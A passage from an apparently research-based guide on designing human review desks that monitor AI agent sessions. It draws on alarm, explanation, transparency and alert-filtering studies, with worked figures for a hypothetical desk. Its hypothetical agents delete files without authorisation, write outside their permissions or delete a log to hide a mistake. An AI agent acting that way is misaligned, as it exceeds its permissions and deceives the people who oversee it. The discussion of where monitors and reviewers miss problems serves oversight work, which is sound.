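In the third experiment, checking an alarm took longer, about 14 seconds, but this hardly changed the overall pattern. Participants checked slightly less often, and only three of 60 ignored more than 80% of their alarms. The fourth experiment added a third task, exchanging coolant in the plant, which had a much larger effect. Participants then ignored most alarms when the precision was 10%, but checking remained the most common response at 30% and 50%.

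These comparisons are between separate experiments, so differences between the participants may explain part of the change. Still, they suggest that total workload affects checking more than adding a few seconds to each check does. If a desk makes the trace easy to open but also gives its reviewers other duties, they may still ignore alerts. The invented desk's alerts have a precision of 14%, which is between the level that busy participants mostly ignored and the level they mostly checked.

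Checking was also more attractive in the experiments than it usually is because, as Manzey and colleagues acknowledge, the image always showed whether an alert was true. The reviewers on the invented desk, however, read each trace and still fail to recognise 40% of the true alerts. The seconds a reviewer spends finding the right part of a trace don't help her judge the alert, so a link to the step that triggered it is worth having. She will still need to read around that step, since the detector may have flagged the wrong one.

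### Graded levels and cross-checks together

Wiczorek and Manzey (2014) tested graded alarms with and without a cross-check. Wiczorek and colleagues based their comparison of stages on this experiment. Sixty people used either a yes/no alarm or a three-stage one, and half of each group could check the data. As before, both systems flagged 68 of 100 containers. The graded system divided these into 16 alarms with a precision of 88% and 52 warnings with a precision of 29%.

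| What participants could do | Alert | Acted on without checking | Checked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| act or ignore | yes/no alarm | about 70% | not possible |
| act or ignore | graded: alarm | 99% | not possible |
| act or ignore | graded: warning | 31% | not possible |
| act, ignore or check | yes/no alarm | 1% | 92% |
| act, ignore or check | graded: alarm | 63% | 37% |
| act, ignore or check | graded: warning | 1% | 92% |

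When participants couldn't check the data, they made fewer wrong decisions with the graded alarm than with the yes/no alarm. Letting them check greatly reduced wrong decisions with both alarms and eliminated the difference between them. The graded alarm then saved time, since its users made about 54 checks per 68 alerts, compared with about 63 for users of the yes/no alarm.

People also completed more orders with the graded alarm, whether or not they could check the data. The saving in time is less certain than the gain in accuracy, because Wiczorek and colleagues found no difference in the number of orders completed when they repeated the comparison without a check. They think this was because users of the yes/no alarm acted on fewer alerts the second time, so there was less work for the graded alarms to save.

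Reviewers on a monitoring desk can usually open the trace, so they resemble the participants who could check. The main benefit of levels for them is probably a better use of time. But participants saved time by accepting 63% of the alarms without checking them, and 88% of the alarms were true. If reviewers stopped sessions in the invented desk's upper group without reading them, 70% of those sessions would be harmless.

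### False alarms and misses affect checking differently

A detector is prone to whichever error it makes more often, false alarms or misses. This depends largely on its threshold, but also on the base rate of faults. The alarm that Manzey and colleagues used produced mainly false alarms when faults were rare and mainly misses when more than 80% of containers were faulty.

People are particularly sensitive to misses. In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, participants almost never checked green lights when 98% of them were correct, but checked about 40% of them when 93% were correct. With the additional task in the fourth experiment, participants checked only about 9%.

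False alarms may also make people doubt a detector when it reports that nothing is there. In *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, Wiczorek and Meyer showed 72 students a blurry picture of nine digits for one second and asked whether it contained a 3. An aid indicated "target" or "no target". Participants could answer at once or give up 2 points to see the picture for three more seconds. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 10, so another look raised the expected score only if it reduced the chance of error by more than 10 percentage points.

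One aid was right 80% of the time whichever answer it gave. Another was prone to false alarms, so only 60% of its "target" signals were right. The third was prone to misses, so only 60% of its "no target" signals were right. Half the students believed they were screening for cancer, and the other half believed they were sorting two types of tissue.

Students rechecked more often when they thought they were looking for cancer, and the difference was largest with the aid that was prone to false alarms. With that aid, the cancer group frequently rechecked both "target" and "no target" signals. With the aid that was prone to misses, students mainly rechecked "no target" signals. Wiczorek and Meyer conclude that false alarms reduce people's confidence in both kinds of signal when the stakes seem high, while misses reduce it only in "no target" signals.

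The evidence for this difference is limited. Students rechecked "no target" signals more often even with the balanced aid, so they may have been afraid of missing a target. The interaction between the type of aid and the type of signal was also not statistically significant, so the conclusion rests largely on the pattern of averages.

If it is right, reviewers on a desk with many false alerts could lose time both reading those alerts and searching sessions that the detector did not flag. On the invented desk, so few unflagged sessions contain a problem that reviewers would find very little by checking them whenever they felt uneasy.

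### Two levels on the invented desk

Reviewers at the invented desk can now spend 4 minutes on each alert in the upper group and 1.7 minutes on each alert in the lower group, for the same total of 1,440 minutes. How many problems they find depends on how their ability to recognize a problem changes with the time they have. The shares in the table are assumptions.

| Group | Alerts | True alerts | Minutes per alert | Total minutes | Assumed share recognised | Problems found |
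|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| upper | 200 | 60 | 4 | 800 | 75% | 45 |
| lower | 375 | 20 | 1.7 | 638 | 50% | 10 |
| both | 575 | 80 | 2.5 on average | 1,438 | 69% | 55 |

The desk would find 55 problems a day instead of 48 with the same reviewers, detector and working hours. An alert in the upper group is nearly six times as likely to be true as one in the lower group. If an extra minute improved recognition equally in both groups, reviewers would therefore find nearly six times as many problems by spending it on the upper group.

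The gain is sensitive to the assumptions. If reviewers recognised 70% of the true alerts in the upper group and 30% in the lower one, they would find 48 problems, the same as without levels. If they skipped the lower group, they would have 7.2 minutes for each upper alert, but would need to recognise 80% of the true ones to find the same 48. None of the experiments measured how recognition improves with reading time, so the desk has to measure this itself, for example by having reviewers read seeded cases at both speeds.

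Even if reviewers kept spending 2.5 minutes on every alert, the levels could also help as evidence. Three quarters of true alerts and 28% of false ones fall in the upper group. By the earlier rule for shifting a criterion, reviewers with a d' of 1 should lower their criterion by about one standard deviation for upper alerts and raise it by about the same amount for lower ones. If their errors were independent of the detector's, they could then recognise about 61 true alerts without stopping more harmless sessions overall than before.

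That figure is an upper limit, and the true limit is probably lower because the reviewers and the detector look at the same traces. To reach that figure, reviewers would also have to stop about two thirds of the harmless sessions in the upper group and hardly any in the lower one. Many people would be uncomfortable with that, and users whose sessions fell in the upper group might reasonably complain. Giving reviewers more time to read sessions in the upper group is a more modest use of the levels, but it doesn't require them to change how they judge the evidence.

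### Keep the levels accurate

The precision stated for each level has to match the share of alerts at that level that are true. That share falls when problems become rarer, even if the detector stays the same. If the invented desk had 10 problem sessions a day instead of 100, the upper group's precision would drop from 30% to 4%. Reviewers who still saw "about 3 in 10 of these are real" would accept alerts on far too little evidence.

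The desk cannot estimate precision from its reviewers' decisions alone. If reviewers recognise half of the 20 true alerts in the lower group, and the desk counts only those, the group's precision will appear to be under 3% instead of 5%. Managers might then give the group even less time. Reviewers would miss more of its problems, and its apparent precision would fall again even though the number of problems had not changed.

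To prevent this, someone should read a random sample of the lower group thoroughly. Reading five alerts a day at ten minutes each would take 50 minutes, about 3% of the desk's time. After 60 working days the sample would contain 300 alerts, about 16 of them true, with a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points. The desk could then detect a doubling in precision, but not a rise from 5% to 7%.

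Reviewers also need to know what the levels mean and be free to act on them. Participants in the Berlin experiments learned the precision of their alarms through practice, and in most of the experiments they also saw the exact figures. New reviewers could practise the same way on past alerts with known answers. Managers should stop judging reviewers by their average time per alert, because a reviewer who happens to receive more upper alerts should take longer.

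The number of levels should depend on how many different responses the desk wants. If reviewers have only a quick reading and a thorough one, two levels are enough. A third level makes sense if it leads to a different response, such as calling a second reviewer. Each additional level leaves fewer alerts per level, so it takes longer to check whether the stated precision is still correct.

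## Decide whether to show the machine's reasons

A likelihood level helps a reviewer judge how suspicious to be of a session, but not what might be wrong with it. Many detectors can also give a reason for each flag. Most experiments with AI advice have not found that showing reasons improves people's performance, while research on unmanned vehicles and power plants often has. The findings differ partly because people use "explanation" to mean very different things.

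### What people mean by an explanation

Suppose the invented desk's detector flags a session in which an agent deleted a folder. The desk could show the reviewer a verdict with a rationale, such as "Unauthorised: the agent deleted project files the user had not asked it to remove". It could instead show the evidence (the deletion, the user's request and the agent's permissions) and leave the conclusion to her. Or it could explain how the detector works, for example that it reads the agent's commands but not the user's messages, and that it often flags routine clean-ups.

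A reviewer who already has the full trace learns very little from the verdict, because she knows the detector's judgement from the flag. The rationale can draw her attention to something she would have overlooked, but it is not further evidence if it is drawn from the trace. Evidence from outside the trace, such as the permissions, may be new to her, and evidence from inside it saves her a search. A description of the detector can help her decide how much weight to give the flag, even though it contains nothing about this session. For example, if she knows that the detector has no access to the user's request, she has a good reason to read the request herself.

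Many displays mix all of these, so an experiment on "explanations" may not reveal which of them helped.

### An ideal reader would not need the reasons

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, apply the value of information to explanations. (Guo also led the work on complementary value described earlier.) Let X be the data about a case, Ŷ the model's prediction, and Z an explanation that software computes from X and Ŷ. If R is again the expected payoff of an ideal decision-maker, then

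R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ)

The proof uses Blackwell's theorem. Anyone who has the data and the prediction could work out the explanation from them, so the explanation adds nothing. By the same reasoning, the prediction also adds nothing if the reviewer can see everything the model used.

The proof assumes an ideal reader who knows how often every possible pattern in a trace goes with a real problem. No actual reviewer knows this, so a rationale can still help, for example by explaining that a command the reviewer didn't recognise copies files to an outside server. Under the proof's conditions, explanations can help only by getting people to use data they already have, so anyone who proposes one should be able to name what reviewers are failing to use. The proof doesn't apply if the detector has data that the reviewer lacks, such as records of the agent's other sessions.

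Guo and colleagues suggest that designers calculate the possible benefit of an explanation in stages. The first quantity is the value of the data, R(X) − R(∅). This doesn't depend on the explanation, and if it is small, no explanation is worth building. The second is R(X) − R(D), the value that people leave unused in their unaided decisions, D. It is worth measuring the explanation's effect, by giving it to some people and not to others, only after these two calculations.

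They applied the method to two earlier experiments in which people classified text with a model's help. People judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive in one experiment and whether reviews of books and beer were positive in the other.

| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| deceptive hotel reviews | highlights on the words that influenced the model | +10 | 7 to 13 |
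| deceptive hotel reviews | two similar reviews | +8 | 4 to 11 |
| deceptive hotel reviews | highlights on random words | +7 | 3 to 10 |
| positive book reviews | four kinds | 0 to +1 | at most −1 to +2 |
| positive beer reviews | four kinds | −2 to 0 | at most −3 to +1 |

People improved almost as much with random highlights, which contained no reasons, as with the real ones, and the intervals overlap. Perhaps any highlighting made people readier to follow the model, or made them read more closely. A desk that tested only the real highlights would have credited the model's reasons with a benefit that came mostly from something else.

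The calculation also helps to explain why the two tasks differed. People were poor at spotting deceptive reviews, and their unaided decisions captured only about a fifth of the available value, so they had plenty of room to improve. In the sentiment task, the explanations added almost no information beyond what people's decisions already reflected. Guo and colleagues argue that their method would have predicted this failure. They may be right, but they did the calculation after the fact and for only two experiments.

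They also tried a task closer to supervising AI, in which the reader judged whether a model's training data had included toxic comments. The explanations listed the model's most important internal features. Accuracy rose by 4 percentage points with five features and did not rise with one. However, another language model, Qwen3-14B, simulated the readers, so the result doesn't show how people would do.

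### Explanations make little difference on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest comparison of people, AI systems and the two together. It combines 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, so the AI systems are now old. It expresses differences as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

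| Experiments | Person with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | Person with AI, compared with the person alone |
|---|---|---|
| all | −0.23 | +0.64 |
| AI's explanation shown | −0.25 | +0.62 |
| no explanation shown | −0.21 | +0.65 |
| AI's confidence shown | −0.12 | +0.59 |
| confidence not shown | −0.29 | +0.66 |

People working with AI did considerably better than people working alone, but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone. Neither explanations nor displayed confidence made a significant difference to either comparison. A desk that must keep a person in charge may care only about the comparison with people working alone.

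These comparisons are weaker than they look because the experiments that showed explanations were separate from those that did not, and they differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems. Any of these differences could hide a real benefit. Still, the results make it unlikely that explanations generally make people much better at using AI advice.

Whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered much more. When people were better, the two together outperformed either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the two together did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same set-up for different tasks. People identified 81% of birds correctly, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. With fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect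 that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If they are right, explanations are least likely to help the people who are worst at the task.

The more recent analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combines 420 papers and covers only generative AI, the kind that writes text or produces images. It finds much the same pattern. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). This time, people gained more over working alone when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002).

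That is some evidence in favour of explanations. A plausible reason for the change is that a language model's explanation, unlike a highlighted word, can include facts and methods that the person did not know. But a larger gain over working alone could also mean that people copied good advice more often. The authors call the analysis exploratory, and tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests. AI agents also did nearly all the searching, reading and data extraction, and the authors checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage.

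### Why research on transparency is more favourable

Engineers who study control rooms and vehicles usually call it transparency when an automated system shows what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments on transparency. Most of the studies that measured how well people responded to a system's proposals found that transparency helped them accept correct proposals and reject incorrect ones without adding to their workload. People who supervised a system and could step in also tended to do better with transparency. The effects were unclear when people only had to watch.

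*Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* (Sargent, Walters and Wickens, 2023), a later meta-analysis, was more favourable still. It found a large benefit to accuracy and a medium benefit to speed, according to *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025). Rajabiyazdi, however, pooled ten studies in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* and could not conclude that transparency improves performance on average, though ten studies may be too few to settle the question.

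One reason for the more favourable results is that all 17 experiments in the review compared a more transparent system with a less transparent one. They do not show that people with a transparent system do better than the system alone, the harder test that Vaccaro and colleagues applied. But Vaccaro and colleagues also found no benefit from explanations when they used the person alone as the baseline, so the choice of baseline cannot be the whole reason.

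The displays also do calculations that people would otherwise have to do themselves. In several of these studies, participants choose which of two unmanned vehicles to send on a mission. They have to compare travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover each vehicle, weight each factor correctly, and adjust for obstacles on the route. A transparent display shows the adjusted scores as bars, and sometimes the sum behind each bar. All the data are already on the map, so an ideal reader would gain nothing from the display, but a student with 60 seconds to decide can gain a good deal from having the arithmetic done, and can check any part of it against the map. Highlighted words in a hotel review don't save the reader any comparable work.

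Another part of the benefit may come from people following the system more often. Sargent and colleagues found that transparency also made people depend more on automation, which raises accuracy whenever the automation is better than the person. Pharmer and colleagues describe an earlier experiment where students steered a simulated ship with an aid that was right 87% of the time. The students followed its advice only 71% of the time, so almost anything that made them follow it more often would have helped.

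The invented desk's alerts are right only 14% of the time. Suppose persuasive rationales lead its reviewers to stop an extra 10% of the sessions behind both true and false alerts. They would find 8 more problems a day and stop about 50 more harmless sessions. With a miss counting ten times as much as a wrong stop, that is a small net gain, but the desk could get the same gain by asking reviewers to stop sessions on less evidence.

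The quality and relevance of the transparency studies also vary. Twelve of the 17 studies in the review used non-experts, and samples ranged from 10 to 176 people. The most realistic studies, which the review credits to Skraaning and Jamieson, put licensed operators in a nuclear plant simulator (*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019)). In two of their experiments, displays showed what the automation was doing to individual components, and operators responded faster and reported less workload. In another, an automated agent ran the whole plant and separate displays showed its activities. Operators then detected fewer deviations and verified less. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the operators could not watch the plant and the agent at the same time, and that the separate displays drew their attention away from the plant. The kind of automation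 also changed, so the displays may not have caused the decline. Still, the result is a reason to put a detector's explanation beside the relevant step of the trace rather than in a separate panel.

Transparency will probably help busy reviewers less than these experiments suggest. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, people had either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject advice. They were more accurate when the system was more transparent, but this did not offset the harm done by the shorter time. *The benefits of automation transparency* (2025) found that transparency improved accuracy only for participants who scored higher on a measure of attention.

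### Descriptions of the system and displayed confidence

Very few experiments isolate the effect of describing how a system works. Pharmer and colleagues told 72 students that their ship-steering aid based its advice on safety, efficiency and the rules for avoiding collisions. These students followed the aid more often than those in the earlier experiment, and steered more safely. But the researchers had also added the collision rules to the aid since that experiment. The students may have followed it more often because its advice now agreed with rules they had learned, rather than because of the description.

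In a second experiment, the aid showed half the participants its confidence in each recommendation, but this brought no benefit. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, also found that transparency improved accuracy but displayed confidence did not. Both results are consistent with the table from Vaccaro and colleagues but seem to contradict the evidence that likelihood levels help people.

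The difference probably comes from what people could do with the information. People with likelihood alarms could choose which alerts to check. The ship experiment presented each recommendation in a separate trial, so participants couldn't save time on a high-confidence recommendation and spend it on a low-confidence one, as reviewers with a queue can.

### Evidence without the verdict

If people tend to follow verdicts, one alternative is to give them the evidence and let them decide. Some of the most relevant experiments concern fact-checking, where a person judges whether a claim is true and can read either a model's explanation or passages from a search engine. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, compared the two in a study of 80 online workers. The workers relied too much on the model when its explanation was wrong. Si and colleagues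 conclude that such explanations may not be a reliable replacement for reading the passages, especially when mistakes could do serious harm. The lower error rate of newer models does not remove this problem, because a reviewer who rarely sees a wrong explanation has little reason to look for one.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind found a similar contrast when they studied how AI could help people check AI output. An AI assistant made people more accurate at verifying facts, but they relied on it too much when it displayed its label, explanation and confidence. When it showed only search results and evidence, their trust was more appropriate.

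In both studies, the evidence came from outside the claim people were judging, so it gave them new information that even an ideal reader could have used. For a monitoring desk, the equivalent is the agent's permissions or the user's request. Lines that the detector selects from a trace the reviewer already has are closer to a rationale, because the selection depends on the detector's judgement. If the detector missed the decisive line, the selection will omit it.

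*Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025), an experiment from the University of Western Australia, separates the information from the recommendation more clearly, but its results support this approach less. In it, 142 students did the unmanned-vehicle task described above. Some saw no extra information, some saw bars showing the computed scores, and some saw both the bars and how the system had calculated the scores. Everyone completed 60 missions with a recommendation and 60 without. The system sometimes overlooked an obstacle or miscalculated its effect, so the bars could be wrong.

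Without a recommendation, students were better at telling whether the system's information was accurate, which suggests that they examined it more closely. But with a recommendation, they chose faster and picked the right vehicle more often. The extra information significantly improved their choices only when it came with a recommendation.

So the verdict made the students better at the task and worse at noticing the system's errors. A desk should probably show the verdict if its reviewers are there to make as many correct decisions as possible and the aid is usually right. If they are there mainly to catch the aid's mistakes, the verdict is likely to interfere. On the invented desk, the reviewers' job is mostly to notice when the detector is wrong, because 86% of its alerts are false.

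When people do better with an AI's help, little of the improvement may come from catching its errors. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people saw an AI system's two most likely answers to questions on which it had low confidence. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's own 37.7% on those questions. They improved mainly by adopting correct suggestions and seldom by overriding wrong ones.

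They also had few chances to correct the AI. The AI was wrong and people were right in only 8.9% of cases, and the AI's confidence was a poor guide to which ones. The AI alone was right 68.9% of the time, so even someone who always knew whether to believe the AI's answer or the human one could have reached only about 78%.

### Reasons that are easier to check than the answer

Explanations have had disappointing average results, but their defenders make a good argument that an explanation helps when it lets a person verify the answer with less effort than working it out. Guo and colleagues attribute a version of this view to Fok and Weld, who hold that explanations must be verifiable to aid decisions. Most explanations in past experiments were not verifiable. For example, nobody can confirm that a hotel review is fake by looking at the highlighted words.

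The reply fits some kinds of alert very well. Suppose each of the invented desk's alerts came with a reason that named one step and the rule it broke, such as "step 212 wrote to a folder outside the agent's permissions". A reviewer could check the step against the permissions in about a minute, while reading the trace takes 2.5 minutes. Suppose also that these checks are always right, and that the detector names the actual violation in 60 of the 80 true alerts.

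Checking all 575 reasons would take the reviewers 575 minutes and find 60 problems. They would then have 865 minutes left to read the other 515 sessions, or about 1.7 minutes each. If they recognised half of the remaining 20 true alerts at that speed, they would find 70 problems a day, compared with 48 now. On the same assumptions, they would still find 48 if the detector named the actual violation in only 16 of the 80 true alerts.

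The assumption that reviewers keep reading matters because they may be tempted to dismiss an alert when its stated reason is wrong, even though the session may contain a different violation. If the detector named the actual violation in only 30 of the 80 true alerts and reviewers dismissed all the others, they would find 30 problems a day and be much worse off than without the reasons.

People usually interpreted a decisive test correctly in the coding experiment described earlier, but reviewers are less certain to carry out the check. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) studied a task in which participants paid to verify the advice. Greater transparency led them to verify less often, and their decisions were no more accurate. A desk could avoid this problem by having software look up the permissions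 and display them beside the step.

Suppose a second model reviews the alerts and explains why some sessions are harmless, with reasons such as "the agent did nothing that the user had not asked for". That claim covers everything the agent did, so a reviewer can verify it only by reading the whole trace, and the explanation saves no time. Reasons to suspect a session usually point to something specific, while reasons to clear one depend on the absence of problems anywhere. Such explanations will therefore tend not to save time on the alerts that reviewers would most like to get rid of. Claims about motive are also hard to verify. A reviewer can quickly confirm that an agent deleted a log, but not that it did so to hide a mistake.

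If the second model cleared 400 of the 575 alerts and reviewers accepted its reasons without checking, they would save 1,000 minutes a day. If 20 of those 400 alerts were true, reviewers would also miss 12 problems they would otherwise have found. That might be a good trade, because they could spend the time on the other 175 alerts. But they would save the same amount of time if the model gave verdicts without reasons. The desk would in effect be letting the model filter its alerts, so it should judge the model by how often it clears a real problem, and a convincing explanation is very weak evidence about that.

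Guo and colleagues argue that an explanation doesn't have to be verifiable. They point out that even a summary of a model's overall accuracy, which can't verify any particular answer, may help if it leads people to make better use of their own knowledge. For example, if the desk's records showed that only 5% of flags on routine clean-ups were true, reviewers could reasonably give those flags less weight and rely more on their own reading of the user's request. Reviewers couldn't confirm this figure from the session in front of them, so the desk would have to keep it accurate.

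## Choose which alerts and which advice reach the reviewer

The detector's threshold is already a filter, like a model that clears alerts before anyone reads them. On the invented desk, it keeps 9,425 of the day's 10,000 sessions from the reviewers, including 20 with a problem. Moving the threshold takes no new software or screen space, so it makes sense to check it before adding information.

### Set the threshold for the detector and the reviewers together

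Designers usually choose the threshold that gives the best hit and false-alarm rates for the detector alone. Sorkin and Woods modelled the detector and the person as two noisy, partly correlated channels and found that this threshold does not give the best results for the two together. They concluded that designers could improve results greatly by considering the person's workload when they set the threshold.

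A reviewer can dismiss a false alert but can't catch a problem the detector never flagged, which is a reason to set a lower threshold for a detector with a reviewer behind it than for one acting alone. But every false alert takes time away from the true ones, so there is also a reason to set a higher threshold when reviewers are busy. The standard formula for the best threshold accounts for neither effect, because it includes only the base rate and how harmful each kind of mistake is.

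Suppose the invented desk raises its threshold until the false-alarm rate falls from 5% to 1%. With the same d' of about 2.5, the hit rate falls from 80% to 56%. Reviewers receive 155 alerts instead of 575, so they have 9.3 minutes for each instead of 2.5. Since only 56 of the 155 alerts are true, reviewers must recognise about 86% of the true alerts, up from 60%, to find the same 48 problems.

Whether they can do this depends on how much the extra time helps. For illustration, suppose that reviewers who spend t minutes on each alert recognise this share of the true ones:

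0.9 × (1 − 3^(−t/2.5))

The formula gives the current 60% at 2.5 minutes and about 75% at 4 minutes, as assumed earlier for the upper group of alerts, and levels off at 90%.

| False-alarm rate | Alerts | True alerts | Share needed to find 48 | Found by three reviewers | Found by six reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 155 | 56 | 86% | 50 | 51 |
| 2% | 265 | 67 | 72% | 55 | 60 |
| 5% | 575 | 80 | 60% | 48 | 64 |
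| 10% | 1,079 | 89 | 54% | 35 | 55 |

Of these four settings, 2% is best for three reviewers and 5% for six, although the detector, the base rate and the costs are the same. A desk that gains or loses staff should therefore reconsider its threshold. The threshold can also be too strict. At a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, only 46 true alerts would remain, so even perfect reviewers would find fewer problems than they do now.

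Counting wrong stops favours stricter settings. At the 1% setting, reviewers see 99 false alerts, and if they still misjudge 23% of them, they stop about 23 harmless sessions a day instead of 114. If a miss counts ten times as much as a wrong stop, the desk is no worse off as long as reviewers recognise at least about 69% of the true alerts.

These figures assume that the detector's scores follow normal distributions. That assumption is least reliable at the extremes, where a strict threshold lies. A team with enough past cases should count how many true alerts each threshold would have kept.

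### Suppress, rank or group

A desk can also keep the same threshold and change how it handles the resulting alerts. Suppressing an alert takes it off the reviewer's screen, though she may still be able to look it up. Ranking keeps every alert in the queue but puts the most suspicious first. Grouping presents several related alerts as one item.

Ranking and suppression can have the same effect on a busy day. If the three reviewers took the alerts in order of score and spent 5.4 minutes on each, they would get through the top 265 and find the same 55 problems as with the 2% threshold. On a quiet day they could read further down the list, whereas a fixed threshold would leave them with more time per alert than they could use well. Ranking also leaves a record of which alerts nobody read. Its main disadvantage is that reviewers always face a long queue and may hurry to finish it.

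Grouping saves time without discarding low-scoring alerts, but it works only if the alerts in a group are alike. Suppose 200 of the desk's 575 alerts come from ten scheduled jobs, and reviewers read one session from each job. They then have 385 items to read and 3.7 minutes for each, enough to recognise about 73% of the true alerts. If none of the 190 unread sessions contains a problem, reviewers find 58 problems a day instead of 48. If 14 of the unread sessions do, reviewers find no more problems than they would without grouping.

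The danger is a job that behaves properly almost every night but once deletes the wrong folder. Software could reduce this risk by removing from the group any session that touched a folder or server the others did not.

### What operators prefer and how they perform

The most careful comparison of these methods is the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance* (2000), which tested six two-person crews of professional operators in a full nuclear plant simulator in Norway. Each crew worked through 16 scenarios, half of them complex. The alarm system removed either nothing, nuisance alarms (about half the total), or both nuisance and redundant alarms (about three quarters). The removed alarms either went to a separate low-priority screen or were hidden unless the operator asked for them.

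All 12 operators ranked the unfiltered system last, and ten ranked the one that removed the most alarms first. Ten also preferred to look up removed alarms on request rather than see them on a low-priority screen, because they found little of use on that screen and worried that it would distract them.

The crews' performance hardly changed. Every crew detected the faults and handled them effectively, and measured plant performance was no better with one alarm system than with another. Workload and task scores sometimes differed, mostly with the complexity of the scenario. The researchers were cautious about individual results because they had run so many statistical tests.

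The researchers considered whether poor scenarios or measures had hidden a real difference, and rejected both explanations. They think the alarm systems were all well designed and operators adapted, for instance by switching to other displays when the alarm list grew too long. This is plausible, but with only six crews the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Reviewers on a monitoring desk also have fewer displays to fall back on, so filtering may well help or harm them more.

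The operators' comments help explain when filtering could do harm. After a reactor shuts down, they use many routine alarms to confirm that equipment has responded as expected, so they did not want these removed completely. They were also reluctant to scroll through pages of alarms and mostly stopped doing so when they were busy. An alarm that they could still retrieve may therefore go unread when it is most needed. One operator said he preferred the greatest reduction in alarms only on the assumption that the filtering logic was always correct.

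More recent work has still not established whether higher ratings go with better performance. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, divided 92 volunteers into four groups in a simulated formaldehyde plant. The group with prioritised alarms and paper procedures rated the support from its procedures slightly higher than the other groups did. The researchers left the effect on performance to a later analysis.

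### Evidence from security operations centres

Security teams have plenty of software for filtering alerts but little evidence about how it affects analysts. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, lists 26 core studies on triage and ranking and reports that some used only simulated alerts. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) proposes a 40-participant study as future work but so far relies on simulation.

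An exception is *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Security Operations* (2026), in which four analysts made 13,798 decisions on past alerts. Two analysts with a well-ranked queue escalated only true alerts and agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.59 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). With an unranked queue, agreement was close to chance, and three analysts escalated 62%, 17% and 24% of the same alerts.

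The difference in agreement is useful to know, but the precision is weak evidence that ranking improves judgement. If a ranked queue contains a larger share of true alerts, analysts will be right more often when they escalate one, even if they judge no better. The analysts may also have worked unusually fast, taking less than two seconds per decision if each did two sessions of about 45 minutes, as the paper describes.

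A ranking can also be worse than none. *CT0* (2026) reports a test on 1.59 million recorded alerts, which the researchers combined into 47,064 groups by computer, type of alert and five-minute period. They assumed that analysts could review a quarter of the groups. A trained model's ranking put only 6.0% of the groups linked to known events into that quarter, compared with 42.4% for ranking by alert count alone and an expected 25% or so for a random order. The model had only the alert types and rough counts, so the result is not evidence against trained rankings in general, but it does suggest that a desk should compare any new ranking with a random order and with the simplest rule available.

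Some teams may gain more by making each alert quicker to handle than by removing alerts. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes researchers who worked inside a security operations centre and saw analysts repeatedly collecting evidence from several systems. They built an AI companion that gathers this evidence and drafts the report but leaves the decision to the analyst.

### Show advice only where it reduces errors

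Once an alert reaches a reviewer, the desk still has to choose whether to show advice with it, such as a second model's verdict. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, derive a rule for this choice. Let x be what the desk knows about a case beforehand, r₀(x) the expected loss when people decide such cases without the advice, and r₁(x) the expected loss when they have it. Then

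VoI(x) = r₀(x) − r₁(x)

Like Horvitz and Barry's value of displayed information, VoI(x) measures what people actually do, so it can be negative. If the desk can show the advice on at most a share B of its cases, the best policy is to show it where VoI(x) is positive and in the top share B of all cases.

Suppose the invented desk's alerts fall into three types, with the following error rates. For simplicity, a miss and a wrong stop count equally, though the rule also works with unequal losses.

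| Type of alert | Alerts | Errors without advice | Errors with advice | VoI, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deleted files | 100 | 40% | 28% | +12 |
| data sent outside | 150 | 30% | 25% | +5 |
| routine clean-ups | 325 | 19% | 22% | −3 |

Showing the advice on every alert would prevent about 10 errors a day. Showing it on every alert except routine clean-ups would prevent about 20. If the desk could provide advice on only 30% of alerts, the best choice would be all the deletions and 72 of the outside transfers, which would prevent about 16.

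Advice doesn't always help with hard cases, so showing it on the hardest ones may not improve accuracy. Giacchetta and colleagues tested this using people's earlier judgements of whether emails were fraudulent. People were right about 79% of the time without a model's prediction and 76% with it. When predictions were shown on the emails a classifier was least certain about, accuracy fell steadily as more emails included one. The researchers' own rule for choosing emails reached about 81% accuracy when it could show predictions on up to 30% of them.

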